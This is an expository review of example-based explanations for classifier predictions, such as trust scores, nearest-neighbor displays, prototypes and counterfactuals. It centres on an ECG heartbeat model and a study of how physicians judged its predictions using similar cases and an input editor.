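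Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, use distances and ignore the count. They first remove outliers by dropping from each class the training examples in its sparsest regions, those whose tenth-nearest neighbor in the same class is farthest away. Then they calculate the trust score:

$$\xi(x) = \frac{\text{distance from } x \text{ to the nearest other class}}{\text{distance from } x \text{ to the predicted class}}$$

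The distance to a class is the distance to its closest remaining example. A score above 1 means the predicted class is the closest. A score below 1 is a warning that another class is closer.

The trust score in effect expresses the order of the dots as a number. The following figures are invented. They leave out the filtering step and assume that a typical beat is at a distance of about 1 from its nearest neighbor. The model has labeled all three beats "normal".

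| Neighbors | Normal among the 50 | Distance to nearest normal beat | Distance to nearest fusion beat | Trust score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 10 fusion beats are the farthest | 40 | 1 | 2 | 2.0 |
| The 10 fusion beats are the closest | 40 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| All are normal, but far away | 50 | 6 | 9 | 1.5 |

The count of labels is the same for the first two beats, while the trust score tells them apart.

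Jiang and colleagues prove a guarantee for the score under certain assumptions about how the classes are laid out. With enough data, a high score means that the classifier probably agrees with the best possible classifier, which always picks the most probable class for the input, and a low score means that it probably disagrees. This doesn't guarantee that the label is right, and they note that the score may not predict an error even though it can reveal an unreasonable decision. Where normal and supraventricular beats look the same, even the best possible classifier makes many mistakes, and a high trust score doesn't protect against them.

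In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, the trust score beat the model's own confidence on five standard datasets with relatively few input variables, for neural networks, random forests and logistic regression. The advantage shrank as the classifier became more accurate. On images the score offered little or no improvement, and they call the result on the hardest set, which has 100 classes, essentially negative. A short embedding is evidently not enough to make the score work well, because some of these image embeddings had been compressed to 20 numbers, fewer than the 32 used for heartbeats. I would want a test on heartbeats before trusting the score there.

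### Distance as a warning

The third beat in the table is worrying because all 50 neighbors agree and the trust score is above 1, yet nothing in the training data is close to it. The trust score is a ratio, so it doesn't change if every distance becomes six times as large. Credibility doesn't measure distance either. It relies on an unfamiliar input's neighbors having mixed labels at some layer, which is common but not guaranteed.

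Later methods combine more kinds of evidence. *Birds of a Feather Trust Together* (2022) adjusts a classifier's confidence in a case using both nearby cases and the classifier's own output. On credit-card default data, it generally lowered the confidence scores of misclassified cases, especially where the training data were dense.

Work from 2025 and 2026 uses distance directly. In *Prior Distribution and Model Confidence* (2025), a program accepts an image classifier's prediction only if a set number of nearest neighbors lie within a set radius. A wider radius allows more predictions to be accepted, but their neighbors may be farther away. The designers choose the number and radius using one group of images, then apply them to another.

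*A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) looks only at the class the network predicted. It takes a list of numbers that it derives from the network for each image and measures the distance $d(x)$ to the hundredth-nearest training example in that class. The raw distance depends on the network, so the method turns it into a percentile:

$$s(x) = 1 - \frac{\text{number of known cases with distance} \le d(x)}{\text{number of known cases}}$$

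The known cases are ones the network classified correctly that weren't used to build the comparison set. A score of 0.03 means that the new case is farther from its predicted class than 97% of the known cases were from theirs. The method converts the softmax probability to a percentile in the same way and then combines it with this score.

This conversion would resolve the heartbeat designers' objection to showing distance, because a physician can understand "farther from its neighbors than 97 in 100 beats the model got right" even though she can't use a distance of 6.0. As far as I can tell, no one has tried adding such a line to the heartbeat display.

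Whether to search one class or all of them depends on the question. *Decodable but Not Accessible* (2026) audits eight such scores on the embeddings of 13 versions of a skin-lesion model. One score measures the distance to the $k$-th nearest example in the whole training set. A large distance means that nothing in the training data is close to the image. A distance that is large within the predicted class but small overall suggests that the image belongs to another class.

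A prediction may be doubtful because the input is unlike past cases or because similar past cases have conflicting labels, and a single number can hide which problem has occurred. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) found in *From Misclassifications to Outliers* that classifiers were substantially more reliable with separate scores for unfamiliar inputs and likely errors than with one score for both. Their result isn't specific to neighbors, but it supports showing distance separately from the split of labels, since a physician might repeat the recording if a trace is unfamiliar and ask a colleague if its label is disputed.

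### How the neighbors can mislead

The most serious failure is a wrong prediction whose neighbors all have the predicted label. The neighbors come from the same embedding as the prediction, so they aren't an independent check on it. If the network misses the feature that makes a beat supraventricular, it may place the beat among normal ones, and the histogram will then show 50 normal neighbors beside the wrong label.

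Checking an image's neighbors in earlier layers can help. Papernot and McDaniel altered images slightly to fool a network, and found that in the early layers the altered images often still had neighbors from the correct class. One kind of attack cut a digit-recognition network's accuracy to 0.7%, and voting over the neighbors from all the layers raised it to 94.4%. Against another kind of attack, voting reached only 16.8% accuracy. They also designed an attack to imitate another image's representation in the first layer they checked. It succeeded on 19.6% of digits and 70% of house numbers, although many of the altered images had also become ambiguous to people.

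Another remedy is to take the neighbors from a different network, as *Prior Distribution and Model Confidence* does. A second network may not make the same mistakes as the first, but its neighbors don't show how the first network represents the case.

A rare kind of beat may have too few similar training examples to fill the list. The dataset's "ventricular ectopic" class, for example, covers several distinct conditions, some of which may have few examples. If only 20 training beats resemble the new one, even a perfect embedding must fill the other 30 of the 50 places with beats of other kinds, so the correct label can't be in the majority. Supraventricular beats are 2.7% of the data, and Suresh and colleagues suspect both that the model hasn't learned to separate them precisely and that there aren't enough similar ones to fill the list. A shorter list would help with the shortage, but each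 neighbor would then count for more, and one mislabeled beat could change the result.

The labels may be wrong, or may rest on information that the model never had, such as the beats before and after the one in question. If neighbors' labels disagree because of missing information, more training data of the same kind wouldn't remove the disagreement, because the information isn't in the trace. Labeling mistakes also make neighbors disagree, and *Efficient, Validation-Free Intrinsic Quality Estimation for Large-Scale Face Recognition Datasets* (2026) describes a line of work that uses this disagreement to find mislabeled training data. When Papernot and McDaniel searched for test images with high credibility for a label other than the official one, they also found digits and house numbers whose official label was wrong or debatable. A neighbor with a different label may therefore be evidence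 against the prediction or just an error in the archive. A physician who can see the trace has some chance of telling which.

Finally, people may not see why a neighbor counts as similar. Cunningham and Nugent (2009) noted in *Gaining insight through Case-Based Explanation* that showing only the nearest neighbor has shortcomings, partly because its relevance may be unclear to the user. When a physician can't see the resemblance, the network has either picked up something real that she doesn't look for, relied on something irrelevant, or found no better match, and the neighbors alone can't show which. A near neighbor can also be atypical of the predicted class. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) found that, for 100 images, plain nearest neighbors were farther from the typical member of that class than examples chosen using the class's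 features. This is one reason some designers choose cases by other rules.

### Are the neighbors the model's reasons?

What similar past cases can show about a prediction depends on where the prediction came from. In *CogCBR*, the prediction is the result of a vote among past cases, so those cases are the grounds for it. Deep k-Nearest Neighbors also works this way. So did the neighbor screens in the heartbeat study, where physicians judged a prediction that was the most common label among the 50 neighbors. Only the comparison screen, which had a heat map, showed the class to which the network gave the highest probability.

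An ordinary network doesn't use its training examples when it makes a prediction. If someone deleted all 81,123 stored beats, its output would stay the same, whereas a neighbor vote would become impossible. Neighbors that a program retrieves afterward therefore played no part in producing the label. They can still help a physician who only wants to know whether to accept it, because the labels physicians gave to similar beats are evidence about what this beat is.

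When the network and the neighbor vote give different labels, at least one of them is wrong, so they can't disagree more often than their error rates added together. On Papernot and McDaniel's handwritten digits, the network was right 99.2% of the time and the neighbor vote 99.1%, so they could disagree on at most 1.7% of images. For house numbers, with accuracies of 90.6% and 90.9%, the limit is 18.5%. An interface that shows the network's label above neighbors that favor another one could look broken, but the conflict is a useful warning.

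Even when neighbors produce the prediction, they explain only part of it. The physician can check the count, but which beats get counted depends on 32 numbers that she can't interpret. The neighbors will usually share several features with her beat, and the list doesn't show which of those features made the network treat the beats as similar.

Papernot and McDaniel examined a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football, which a well-known image network had labeled "basketball". Earlier researchers had presented the photograph as an example of bias over skin color. The ten nearest training images in the "basketball" class fitted that explanation, since they showed seven black and three white players, but they also showed a ball of similar color, often in the air near the top of the picture, as in the photograph. When Papernot and McDaniel cropped out the football, the label changed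 to "racket", and the nearest training images were now of white tennis players, many dressed in white on a green lawn with one hand raised. The change suggests that the ball mattered, but it doesn't rule out an effect of skin color. Testing for that effect would require changing only the skin color in the photograph.

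## Which cases should the interface show?

The 50 neighbors in the heartbeat display can have any label, so beats from other classes appear whenever they are close enough. Many other interfaces show only cases with the predicted label, so a user can't see whether another class is a better match. Suppose a model mislabels a photograph of another seabird as "Caspian Tern", and the screen shows five Caspian terns beside it. If they look like the bird in the photograph, the label seems right, even if another species looks more like it. If they don't, the user has a reason to doubt the label but no idea what else the bird might be.

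The main options differ in how a program picks the cases and in what a user can learn from them.

| Cases shown | How a program picks them | Question they help answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbors of any class | Takes the stored cases with the closest embeddings | What labels do similar cases have? |
| Neighbors from the predicted class | Does the same, but only among cases with the predicted label | Does this case look like a member of that class? |
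| Neighbors from each likely class | Takes the closest case from each of the most probable classes | Which of these classes does it resemble most? |
| Typical examples of a class | Takes cases near the center of the class, whatever the input | What does this class usually look like? |
| Learned prototypes | Compares parts of the input with example parts chosen during training | Which parts did the model match? |
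| Influential training examples | Estimates how the prediction would change without each training case | Which training cases does the prediction depend on? |
| Counterfactual examples | Finds or generates the closest case that the model puts in another class | What would have to be different for the label to change? |

### When every example has the same label

Typical examples suit someone who doesn't know what a class looks like. But they don't depend on the input, so a physician would see the same few fusion beats beside every beat labeled "fusion".

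Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook (2019), in *The Effects of Example-Based Explanations in a Machine Learning Interface*, tested two kinds of explanation on 1,150 users of QuickDraw, an online game in which a program guesses what the user is drawing. Some users saw normative explanations, which show typical drawings of a class. Others saw comparative explanations, which set the user's drawing beside similar ones. When the program failed to recognize a drawing, users who saw normative explanations felt they understood the program better and thought it more capable. Comparative explanations didn't always improve users' opinion of the program, possibly because they sometimes exposed its limitations.

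Normative examples could mislead someone judging a prediction, because they made the program seem more capable just after it had failed. But the experiment can't show whether either kind of example helps people catch errors, because the users knew what they had drawn and didn't need to decide whether to believe the guess.

Neighbors from the predicted class are harder to dismiss than typical examples because the program picks them for their similarity to the input. The bird dataset used in *PCNN* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) has about 30 training photographs per species, and the five most similar may resemble the input even when the predicted species is wrong. *PCNN* cites an earlier experiment in which people who saw only such examples accepted 81.5% of the wrong predictions. The problem could be worse with heartbeats because the training data contains about 72,000 normal beats, and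 the closest five will probably resemble almost any beat that is even slightly ambiguous.

### Adding the rival classes

Nguyen and colleagues compared two ways of choosing which training images to show with a bird classifier's prediction. They asked 60people without special knowledge of birds to accept or reject the classifier's labels, drawn from 300 photographs it had labeled correctly and 300 it had labeled wrongly. Each person judged 30 photographs, each shown with five training images. For 33 people, all five images showed the predicted species. The other 27 saw the image closest to the photograph from each of the five most probable species.

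| Images shown | Accepted, of correct labels | Accepted, of wrong labels | Right decisions overall | Sensitivity $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five of the predicted species | 91.0% | 77.7% | 54.6% | 0.58 |
| One from each of five likely species | 79.8% | 50.7% | 64.6% | 0.82 |

The last column is calculated from the average acceptance rates. People who saw rival species accepted fewer labels of both kinds, so part of the effect was greater doubt overall. But acceptance of wrong labels fell by 27 points, and acceptance of correct ones by only 11. The increase in $d'$ suggests that the rival images also helped people tell wrong labels from correct ones, although the groups were small.

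Whether this helps in practice depends on how often the classifier is wrong. Half the labels in the experiment were wrong, compared with about 11% in the classifier's ordinary output. If people accepted correct and wrong labels at the same rates on ordinary output, they would make the right decision 83% of the time with the predicted species alone and 76% with the rivals shown too. Accepting every label would be right 89% of the time. For every 10,000 labels, the rival images would help people catch about 310 more errors but lead them to reject about 990 more correct labels. Showing the rivals is therefore worthwhile if accepting a wrong label is more than about three times as harmful as rejecting a correct one.

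A designer could also show rivals only for predictions that are more likely to be wrong. At the acceptance rates in the table, showing rivals raises the overall share of right decisions when more than about 29% of the labels are wrong. People might behave differently when errors are rarer or cases are harder, so designers would have to test this.

Users may not like seeing evidence against a prediction. In *Cases are King*, Gates, Leake and Wilkerson studied a system that uses the most similar of 85 past cases to predict whether someone leaving a pub is over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The 89 participants saw 12 predictions, about half of them wrong, without being told which. They rated on a five-point scale how good and how convincing each explanation was, and whether they would trust the system in future.

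Some screens showed only the nearest case. Others added a table of similarities and differences, a written comparison, or the nearest case with the opposite outcome. Adding the opposite case lowered ratings of convincingness and trust by roughly 0.3 points compared with showing the nearest case alone. Gates and colleagues had expected the opposite case to help people see how far the nearest case applied, but they describe its effect as detrimental.

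The opposite case may not have harmed someone who had to decide whether to accept the prediction. When half the predictions are wrong, people should have limited trust in the system. The ratings don't show whether the opposite case made people doubt the wrong predictions more than the correct ones, and no one had to accept or reject a prediction. A designer who chose the screen with the highest ratings might therefore remove the case that would have exposed an error. Gates and colleagues also describe an earlier study by Doyle and colleagues, in which the opposite case had little effect overall but was useful when people thought the recommendation was incorrect.

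Even among cases with the same label, the most similar isn't always the most useful. Doyle and colleagues also tried choosing a supporting case closer to the decision boundary, the line where the prediction changes, instead of the nearest neighbor. If the system predicts that a man who had six drinks is over the limit, a similar man who was over the limit after five drinks supports the prediction better than one who had seven. People favored such cases for decisions about hospital treatment of bronchiolitis, a lung infection, but not for the alcohol task or for a third task from an online clinic.

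### Similar to the model or similar to people?

Comparing classes only works if the user can see why the cases count as similar. According to Microsoft, common pitfalls of explaining by example include using similarity criteria that mean nothing to users and showing too few or too many examples.

Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support*, trained an embedding to match human judgments. They showed online workers a reference image $x^r$ and two others, and asked which of the two looked more like it. If $x^+$ is the image that a worker chose and $x^-$ the other, training minimizes

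$$\lambda \cdot \text{classification error} + (1-\lambda)\,\max\big(d(x^r, x^+) - d(x^r, x^-) + 1,\ 0\big)$$

where $d$ is the distance between embeddings and $\lambda$ was 0.5. The second term is zero only when the chosen image is closer to the reference by at least 1. An ordinary classifier is trained on the first term alone, so it has no reason to place images close together just because people find them similar.

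They used 4,000 of these judgments for photographs of butterflies and moths, and 2,000 for chest X-rays that were either normal or showed pneumonia. Then other people without medical training classified new images with the help of one training image from each class, but without seeing the model's prediction. The table gives the share of images they classified correctly.

| Images from the two classes | Butterfly or moth | Chest X-ray |
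|---|---|---|
| Random image from each class | 77.5% | 65.9% |
| Nearest from each class, ordinary embedding | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| Nearest from each class, embedding trained on human judgments | 95.3% | 79.1% |
| Nearest from the predicted class and farthest from the other, ordinary embedding | 79.5% | 77.0% |
| Nearest from the predicted class and farthest from the other, embedding trained on human judgments | 97.8% | 90.0% |

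With the ordinary embedding, seeing the nearest butterfly and the nearest moth helped people less than seeing a random butterfly and a random moth, even though the classifiers trained in the ordinary way were about 97% accurate on both tasks. An embedding can evidently be very good for classification and still be a poor source of examples. Nguyen and colleagues found something similar with birds. Their accuracy in choosing among the likely species was 60.2% when they used only similarity in the classifier's own embedding, and 87.7% when they used a second network they had trained to tell whether two photographs show the same species.

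Liu and colleagues advise against choosing examples as in the bottom two rows, even though those rows look best. They call this method persuasive because people tend to pick the class whose image looks more like the new one, and the program selects images so that this is the predicted class. This produces good results when the model is right 97% of the time, but it carries a danger that the table's totals don't show. When the model is wrong, the screen shows the nearest image from the wrong class and the farthest from the correct class.

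Participants never saw a prediction, so the experiment shows how well cases help people classify images, and only indirectly how well they would judge a model's label. Their 79.1% accuracy on X-rays was also well below the model's. Physicians already know what to look for in an X-ray and may see similarities that laypeople miss, so they may need different examples. *I-CEE* (2023) proposes a framework that chooses example images according to the user's expertise.

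### Prototypes and what counts as a match

Some models use examples to make the prediction itself. ProtoPNet, an image classifier, learns a set of prototypes for each class, which are the embeddings of small image patches. In a version for birds, it has 10 for each of 200 species. At the end of training, a program replaces each prototype with the closest patch embedding from a training photograph of that species, so that it can show people the patch. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, give the score for the similarity between a patch embedding $z$ in a new photograph and a prototype $p$:

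$$s(z, p) = \log\frac{\lVert z - p\rVert + 1}{\lVert z - p\rVert + \epsilon}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a small positive constant. The score is close to zero when the two embeddings are far apart and high when they nearly coincide. ProtoPNet takes each prototype's highest score anywhere in the photograph and uses a weighted sum of these scores to determine the class. The prototypes are therefore part of how the model makes its prediction, unlike neighbors retrieved afterward.

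People may still be unable to follow the match between a prototype and part of an image. Hoffmann and colleagues altered bird photographs with noise too faint for people to notice. The network still predicted the correct species, but in one example it now matched a prototype of a bird's head to the bird's stomach, with a higher score than it had given the real head.

Someone has to craft such noise deliberately, so the researchers' other experiment is more worrying for everyday use. They trained ProtoPNets after compressing the photographs of half the species into low-quality JPEG files. A compressed test photograph then matched its prototypes well, but the scores fell sharply for the original, which looks almost the same to a person. The network was responding partly to the compression, and nothing in the display showed this. Medical images from different devices could cause the same problem.

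Hoffmann and colleagues present these results as a call for caution and don't dispute that prototypes are generally useful. Training on altered images made the matches more robust but lowered accuracy. They also note that anyone can see the mistake when a stomach is matched to a head, but a mistaken match in a medical image would be much harder to spot.

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested explanations from ProtoPNet, a second prototype model called ProtoTree, and two methods that produce heat maps on nearly 1,000 people. Participants found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. When asked to pick the correct prediction from four shown with their explanations, they were right only 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The experimenters hid the class names so that participants couldn't rely on what they already knew. The study also found that the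 prototype models' similarity judgments differed from people's.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that this test was unfair to prototypes. The display grouped them by class and left out the similarity scores, so participants didn't see how the model reaches its decision. Participants also had to give fine-grained ratings of vague concepts, and such ratings vary a lot between people. The objection about the display is reasonable, but Kim and colleagues had simplified the display because of their pilot studies. A full ProtoPNet explanation contains 10 patches with their source images, heat maps, scores and weights. A full ProtoTree explanation has up to 10 decision steps, which overwhelmed people in the pilots. A complete display may be more faithful to the model but impractical for a physician who has a minute or two.

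### Influential examples

A prediction may depend heavily on training cases that aren't among the input's nearest neighbors. The direct way to find them is to delete each training case in turn, retrain the model and see how the prediction changes. For the heartbeat data, that would mean training the model 81,123 more times.

Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. Let $L(x)$ be the model's error on the new beat, with the predicted label treated as correct, and let $\theta$ be the model's internal settings. The estimated effect of giving training beat $x_i$ slightly more weight is

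$$I(x_i, x) = -\nabla_\theta L(x)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(x_i)$$

Each $\nabla_\theta L$ lists how fast the error on that beat changes as each setting changes, and $H$ describes how the slope of the total training error changes around the current settings. A strongly negative value means the training beat supports the prediction. If a physician found that the most influential beats had the wrong labels, she would have good reason to doubt the prediction.

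The estimate is fragile because large networks often don't meet its assumptions, which are that training has reached a stable minimum and that a small change in the data moves the settings only slightly. Networks can also settle on different settings when they are trained twice on the same data, so an example that matters in one training run may matter less in another. Engineers can check the top few examples by retraining without them, but not while a patient waits. Suresh and colleagues note that technical constraints make it hard to produce influential examples quickly. Even an accurate estimate may point to a beat that looks nothing like the patient's, which wouldn't help in comparing two possible labels.

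### Counterfactuals, generated or real

A counterfactual example is more directly useful for that comparison, because it shows what separates the predicted class from another. One way to produce it is to change the input until the label changes, while keeping the changes as small as possible:

$$\min_{x'}\ d(x, x') \quad \text{such that the label of } x' \text{ differs from the label of } x$$

The result depends on how the designer defines the distance $d$, and Suresh and colleagues describe how best to define it as an open question. If $d$ measures only the total change in the trace, the program may return a beat with a tiny jitter that no heart would produce. This beat would show that the prediction is easy to change, but it would not teach the physician how a supraventricular beat differs from a normal one. Suresh and colleagues also warn about hidden assumptions about what people can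 change. For example, a counterfactual might require a loan applicant to earn more while keeping the same job.

Counterfactuals may still teach people how a system behaves, but predicting what a system will do is different from knowing when it is wrong. According to Gates and colleagues, a study by Warren and colleagues found that counterfactuals were slightly better than causal explanations at helping people predict the output of an alcohol-limit system.

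Retrieving a real case from another class avoids showing people impossible inputs. *Predicting and Explaining Mobile UI Tappability with Vision Modeling and Saliency Analysis* (Schoop and colleagues, 2022) uses this approach for a model that predicts whether people will think they can tap a given part of a phone screen. The stored examples are sorted into two lists, one with predicted probabilities of "tappable" above 65% and one below 35%. For each new screen, the interface shows the five nearest examples from both lists.

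Real examples can be too different from the case being judged to be informative. For a "Dismiss" button that the model rated 99% tappable, the "not tappable" examples were a mixture of text, icons and pictures. Schoop and colleagues suspect that nearly everything similar to the button was another button, so the program had to include much less similar elements to fill the "not tappable" list. One of the 13 professional designers who tried the tool said that comparing a heading with a button felt like comparing apples to oranges, and another asked to see how similar each example was. At least five wrote favorably about the contrasting examples, mostly as a source of design ideas. The trial didn't test whether the examples helped anyone notice a wrong prediction.

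The lists also use the model's predictions rather than human labels. Schoop and colleagues found this more consistent, but human raters had judged several of the "not tappable" examples beside the Dismiss button differently. Such examples can help someone learn how the model sorts screens, but someone checking whether its prediction is right should see the human labels, because a second prediction from the same model may contain the same mistake.

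### Choosing between two plausible classes

Suppose the heartbeat model gives 0.55 to supraventricular and 0.45 to normal. Showing only five supraventricular beats would make the first label look plausible, and showing only five normal beats would probably do the same for the second. The physician needs to see both sets next to her patient's beat, with the labels other physicians gave them, so she can look for a feature that separates the two sets.

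The interface should also keep showing how many of the 50 nearest neighbors overall have each label. Without these counts, always showing five beats from each class makes a split of 46 to 4 look the same as an even one. The fifth beat from the smaller class would also have to come from outside the 50. Showing how far each set of five is from the beat being classified would help too.

A close match is stronger evidence when it comes from a small class than from a large one. There are about 72,000 normal beats and only about 2,200 supraventricular ones, so the best normal match will often be very close simply because there are more candidates. If the closest supraventricular beats look equally similar, the physician should consider how many beats of each class are nearby before treating the comparison as a tie.

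Both classes may also be wrong. The bird classifier covered 200 species, and the correct one was among its 10 most probable in 98.6% of cases, but 10 pictures are a lot to compare. The heartbeat model has only four classes, so its interface could show the closest beats from all of them, and the physician could see whether a third class fits better or whether none does.

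## What happened when physicians could inspect similar cases and change the input?

A physician who compares the supraventricular beats closest to her patient's with the closest normal ones may guess which difference affects the model's prediction, such as the width of the tall spike. The heartbeat interface lets her test that guess by editing the patient's recorded beat and running the model again.

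### How the input editor works

The editor has four operations, which Suresh and colleagues chose with a cardiologist's help. A user can amplify the trace (make it taller), dampen it, stretch it in time or compress it. She can apply each operation to the whole beat or to a selected part. For example, she could stretch only the QRS complex, the tall spike that appears as the electrical signal spreads through the heart's lower chambers. She can also combine operations.

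After each edit, the model computes a new embedding and the interface finds the 50 training beats closest to it. A new row appears below the previous one, showing the edited trace, a dot for each neighbor and a count of the neighbors' labels. A line connects the two dots of each training beat that appears in both rows, so the user can see which neighbors remain and whether they have moved up or down the order.

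The number of lines depends on how many similar beats are in the training data as well as on the size of the edit. About 72,000 of the training beats are normal, so a slight edit to a typical normal beat could replace nearly all its neighbors with other normal beats. Hardly any lines would remain, but the label would be as secure as before. Only about 650 training beats are fusion beats, so a larger edit to one of those might keep many of the same neighbors because few others are nearby. For a physician checking whether the prediction has changed, the label counts are a better place to start than the lines.

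### Testing an idea about the model

Suresh and colleagues describe a narrow beat that the model labels "supraventricular". A user who suspects that the model is responding to the narrowness can test this by stretching the beat. In their example, stretching it added more normal beats to its neighbors, as expected if the suspicion was right. They also built a prototype for drawings from the QuickDraw game. When they erased the inner rings from a drawing of an onion, nearly all its neighbors became blueberries, which suggests that the model had learned to associate inner rings with onions.

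A result like this shows that the output depends on something the edit changed. It doesn't show that width is the cause, because stretching a beat changes several things at once. Kachuee, Fazeli and Sarrafzadeh (2018), in *ECG Heartbeat Classification*, designed the network that Suresh and colleagues copied, and they describe how a program prepares the traces for it:

1. Take ten seconds of a recording and rescale it so that its lowest point is 0 and its highest is 1.
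2. Find the tall spikes, which are peaks with a height of at least 0.9.
3. Calculate the median time between spikes, $T$.
4. For each spike, cut out a piece of the recording that lasts $1.2\,T$.
5. Add zeros until every piece has the same length.

The length of a trace before the zeros therefore depends on the patient's heart rate. At 75 beats a minute, $T$ is 0.8 seconds and the trace lasts 0.96 seconds. If a physician stretches it by a quarter, it lasts 1.2 seconds, as it would for a heart beating 60 times a minute. Stretching also makes the QRS complex a quarter wider, which wouldn't happen if the patient's heart simply slowed down. If the label changes, the model may be responding to the width of the QRS complex, the apparent heart rate or the timing of the later waves. The physician can narrow this down by stretching the QRS complex alone, then stretching a different part by the same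 amount.

A move toward "normal" is also hard to interpret, because the "normal" class in the scheme that Kachuee and colleagues use includes beats with bundle branch block, a conduction fault that widens the QRS complex. A stretched beat may have moved closer to those beats rather than to healthy ones.

A clear result doesn't establish that the label is right. One participant in the heartbeat study was unsure about a beat with mostly ventricular neighbors. It looked almost normal but a little narrow, and the participant took narrowness as a sign of a ventricular beat, so stretching the beat should have made it more normal. When it was stretched, its neighbors did shift toward normal, and the participant became more confident that the original beat was ventricular. But *Premature ventricular contractions* (Scorza and Santangeli, 2026), a review of such beats, describes their typical QRS complex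 as wide, at more than 120 milliseconds. Another participant in the study accepted a ventricular label because the beat was wide.

The first participant may have meant that the whole beat was narrow, and some ventricular beats may differ from the typical pattern. The edit couldn't show whether either was true, because it tested only whether the model behaved as the participant expected. If a person's expectation is wrong and the model matches it, the person can become more confident in a wrong label.

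How much a successful test should raise a physician's confidence depends on how often wrong labels pass the same test. Suppose that 70% of labels like this one are right, and that 90% of the right ones pass. If a share $q$ of the wrong ones also pass, then

$$\Pr(\text{right} \mid \text{passes}) = \frac{0.7 \times 0.9}{0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3\,q}$$

With $q = 0.3$, a successful test raises the chance that the label is right from 70% to about 88%. With $q = 0.8$, that chance rises only to about 72%. A physician making one edit by hand cannot know $q$, but designers could estimate it by applying the same edit to thousands of already labeled beats.

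### Testing small changes

A user can also make small edits without a specific hypothesis, just to see whether the label changes. If slightly stretching the input changes the label from "supraventricular" to "normal", she should rely on the prediction less. One medical student in the study saw this happen and began to doubt that the model could tell those two classes apart.

A model can be right to change its label after a small edit. If the height of the T-wave separates two classes, a small edit to a borderline T-wave should change the beat's class. The edit then shows the physician which part of the trace to examine, and she may want a second recording to measure it properly. A label change is more worrying when she judges that the edit left the beat's class the same.

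A prediction that stays the same after edits is weaker evidence. Another student made several edits to a normal beat, saw it stay normal and felt reassured. But a supraventricular beat that the model had placed deep among normal ones would probably stay "normal" too. Small edits can expose wrong predictions only when they lie close to the boundary between classes. They also test only the changes a person thinks of making. Stretching a trace, for instance, wouldn't produce the faint noise that disrupted the prototype matches in bird photographs.

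### When the edited beat is unlike any real one

Some edits produce a beat that couldn't have come from the original data. Under the recipe above, every beat contains a spike with a height between 0.9 and 1. Amplifying the whole beat by more than about 11% pushes even the lowest spike above 1, higher than anything in the training data. Dampening a full-height spike by more than 10% takes it below 0.9, the program's threshold for detecting a beat. If the interface rescales the beat after each edit, amplifying the whole beat has no effect. Amplifying only the T-wave makes more sense, because its height relative to the spike can differ between real beats.

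If an edit produces a heartbeat that no patient could have, the interface still shows a label count, without any warning. The result may interest an engineer studying how the network behaves, but it has little bearing on the beat the physician has to judge. If the label changes only after such an edit, the change isn't a reason to distrust the original prediction.

Showing a distance percentile beside the neighbors could alert the physician when they are unusually far from the input. Designers could also limit each edit to the range found in real recordings. Suresh and colleagues suggest using automatically generated counterfactuals as starting points for edits, though they note that these can also be unrealistic.

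### How the study worked

Suresh and colleagues recruited 11 physicians and 3 fourth-year medical students through their personal and professional networks. Each took part in a video call and used three screens:

- The baseline screen showed the predicted class, its probability and a heat map of the trace. The heat map came from LIME, a method by Ribeiro and colleagues that runs a model on many altered copies of an input and estimates which parts counted most.
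- The neighbor screen showed the 50 nearest training beats, without the editor.
- The last screen showed the neighbors with the editor.

The first two appeared in random order, and the editor always came third. The experimenters presented each screen as a separate model so that participants wouldn't carry over conclusions from one to the next. They told participants that the models performed well overall and asked them to think aloud as they decided about each beat.

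Each screen had 12 predictions, four of them wrong. The wrong ones were all for abnormal beats, because the model rarely makes mistakes on normal beats. The study therefore can't show whether similar cases help physicians catch false alarms, where the model labels a normal beat as abnormal.

### How often participants agreed with the model

The table gives the average agreement rates, with the standard deviation across participants in parentheses. The last two columns are calculated from the averages.

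| Screen | Accepted, of correct predictions | Accepted, of wrong predictions | Gap | Sensitivity $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability and heat map | 0.64 (0.20) | 0.73 (0.23) | −0.09 | −0.25 |
| Neighbors | 0.70 (0.16) | 0.48 (0.27) | 0.22 | 0.57 |
| Neighbors and editor | 0.67 (0.12) | 0.50 (0.24) | 0.17 | 0.44 |

The gap is the acceptance rate for correct predictions minus the acceptance rate for wrong ones. It would be 1 for someone who accepted every correct prediction and no wrong ones, and about 0 for someone who accepted predictions at random. On the baseline screen it was slightly negative, so participants accepted wrong predictions a little more often than correct ones. With neighbors it was positive, mainly because participants accepted fewer wrong predictions. Their acceptance of correct ones hardly changed, whereas greater caution in general would have lowered both rates.

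If every participant judged every beat, the baseline rates mean they accepted about 72 of 112 correct predictions and 41 of 56 wrong ones. About 36% of the predictions they accepted were wrong, compared with 33% of all the predictions they saw. With neighbors, they accepted about 78 correct predictions and 27 wrong ones, so about 26% of the accepted predictions were wrong. This is an improvement, but physicians with that error rate would still need another check.

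### What participants did with the heat map and the neighbors

The recordings suggest why the baseline screen did so badly. Seven of the 14 participants leaned toward the correct class, saw the model's wrong prediction and then found reasons to justify it. One started to say that a beat was abnormal, noticed that the model had labeled it "normal", and settled on "normal" because of the beat's small QRS complex and the slope of its T-wave. The heat map did little to prevent this. Participants could see which part of the trace it highlighted but often couldn't tell whether that part's height, width or another feature had affected the prediction. Eight participants had trouble using the probability and the highlighting to judge how reliable a prediction was.

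The neighbors gave participants something more familiar to compare. Ten described what they saw in clinical terms, such as the slope after a wave or the interval between two waves. In one case, most of the neighbors were labeled normal, but a participant noticed that the normal ones had a P-wave, the small bump from the heart's upper chambers. Neither the supraventricular neighbors nor the beat being classified had one, so the participant rejected the majority label and correctly chose "supraventricular". Eight participants reasoned from differences between classes in this way.

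All 14 participants said they gave the model's output less weight when the overlaid traces varied a lot, though they didn't treat all variation as a problem. One physician thought some variation was reasonable because the beat was untidy. In a case where the neighbors were split between supraventricular and ventricular, the same physician was also unsure, found it reassuring that the model's prediction was uncertain too, and said the sensible next step was more testing.

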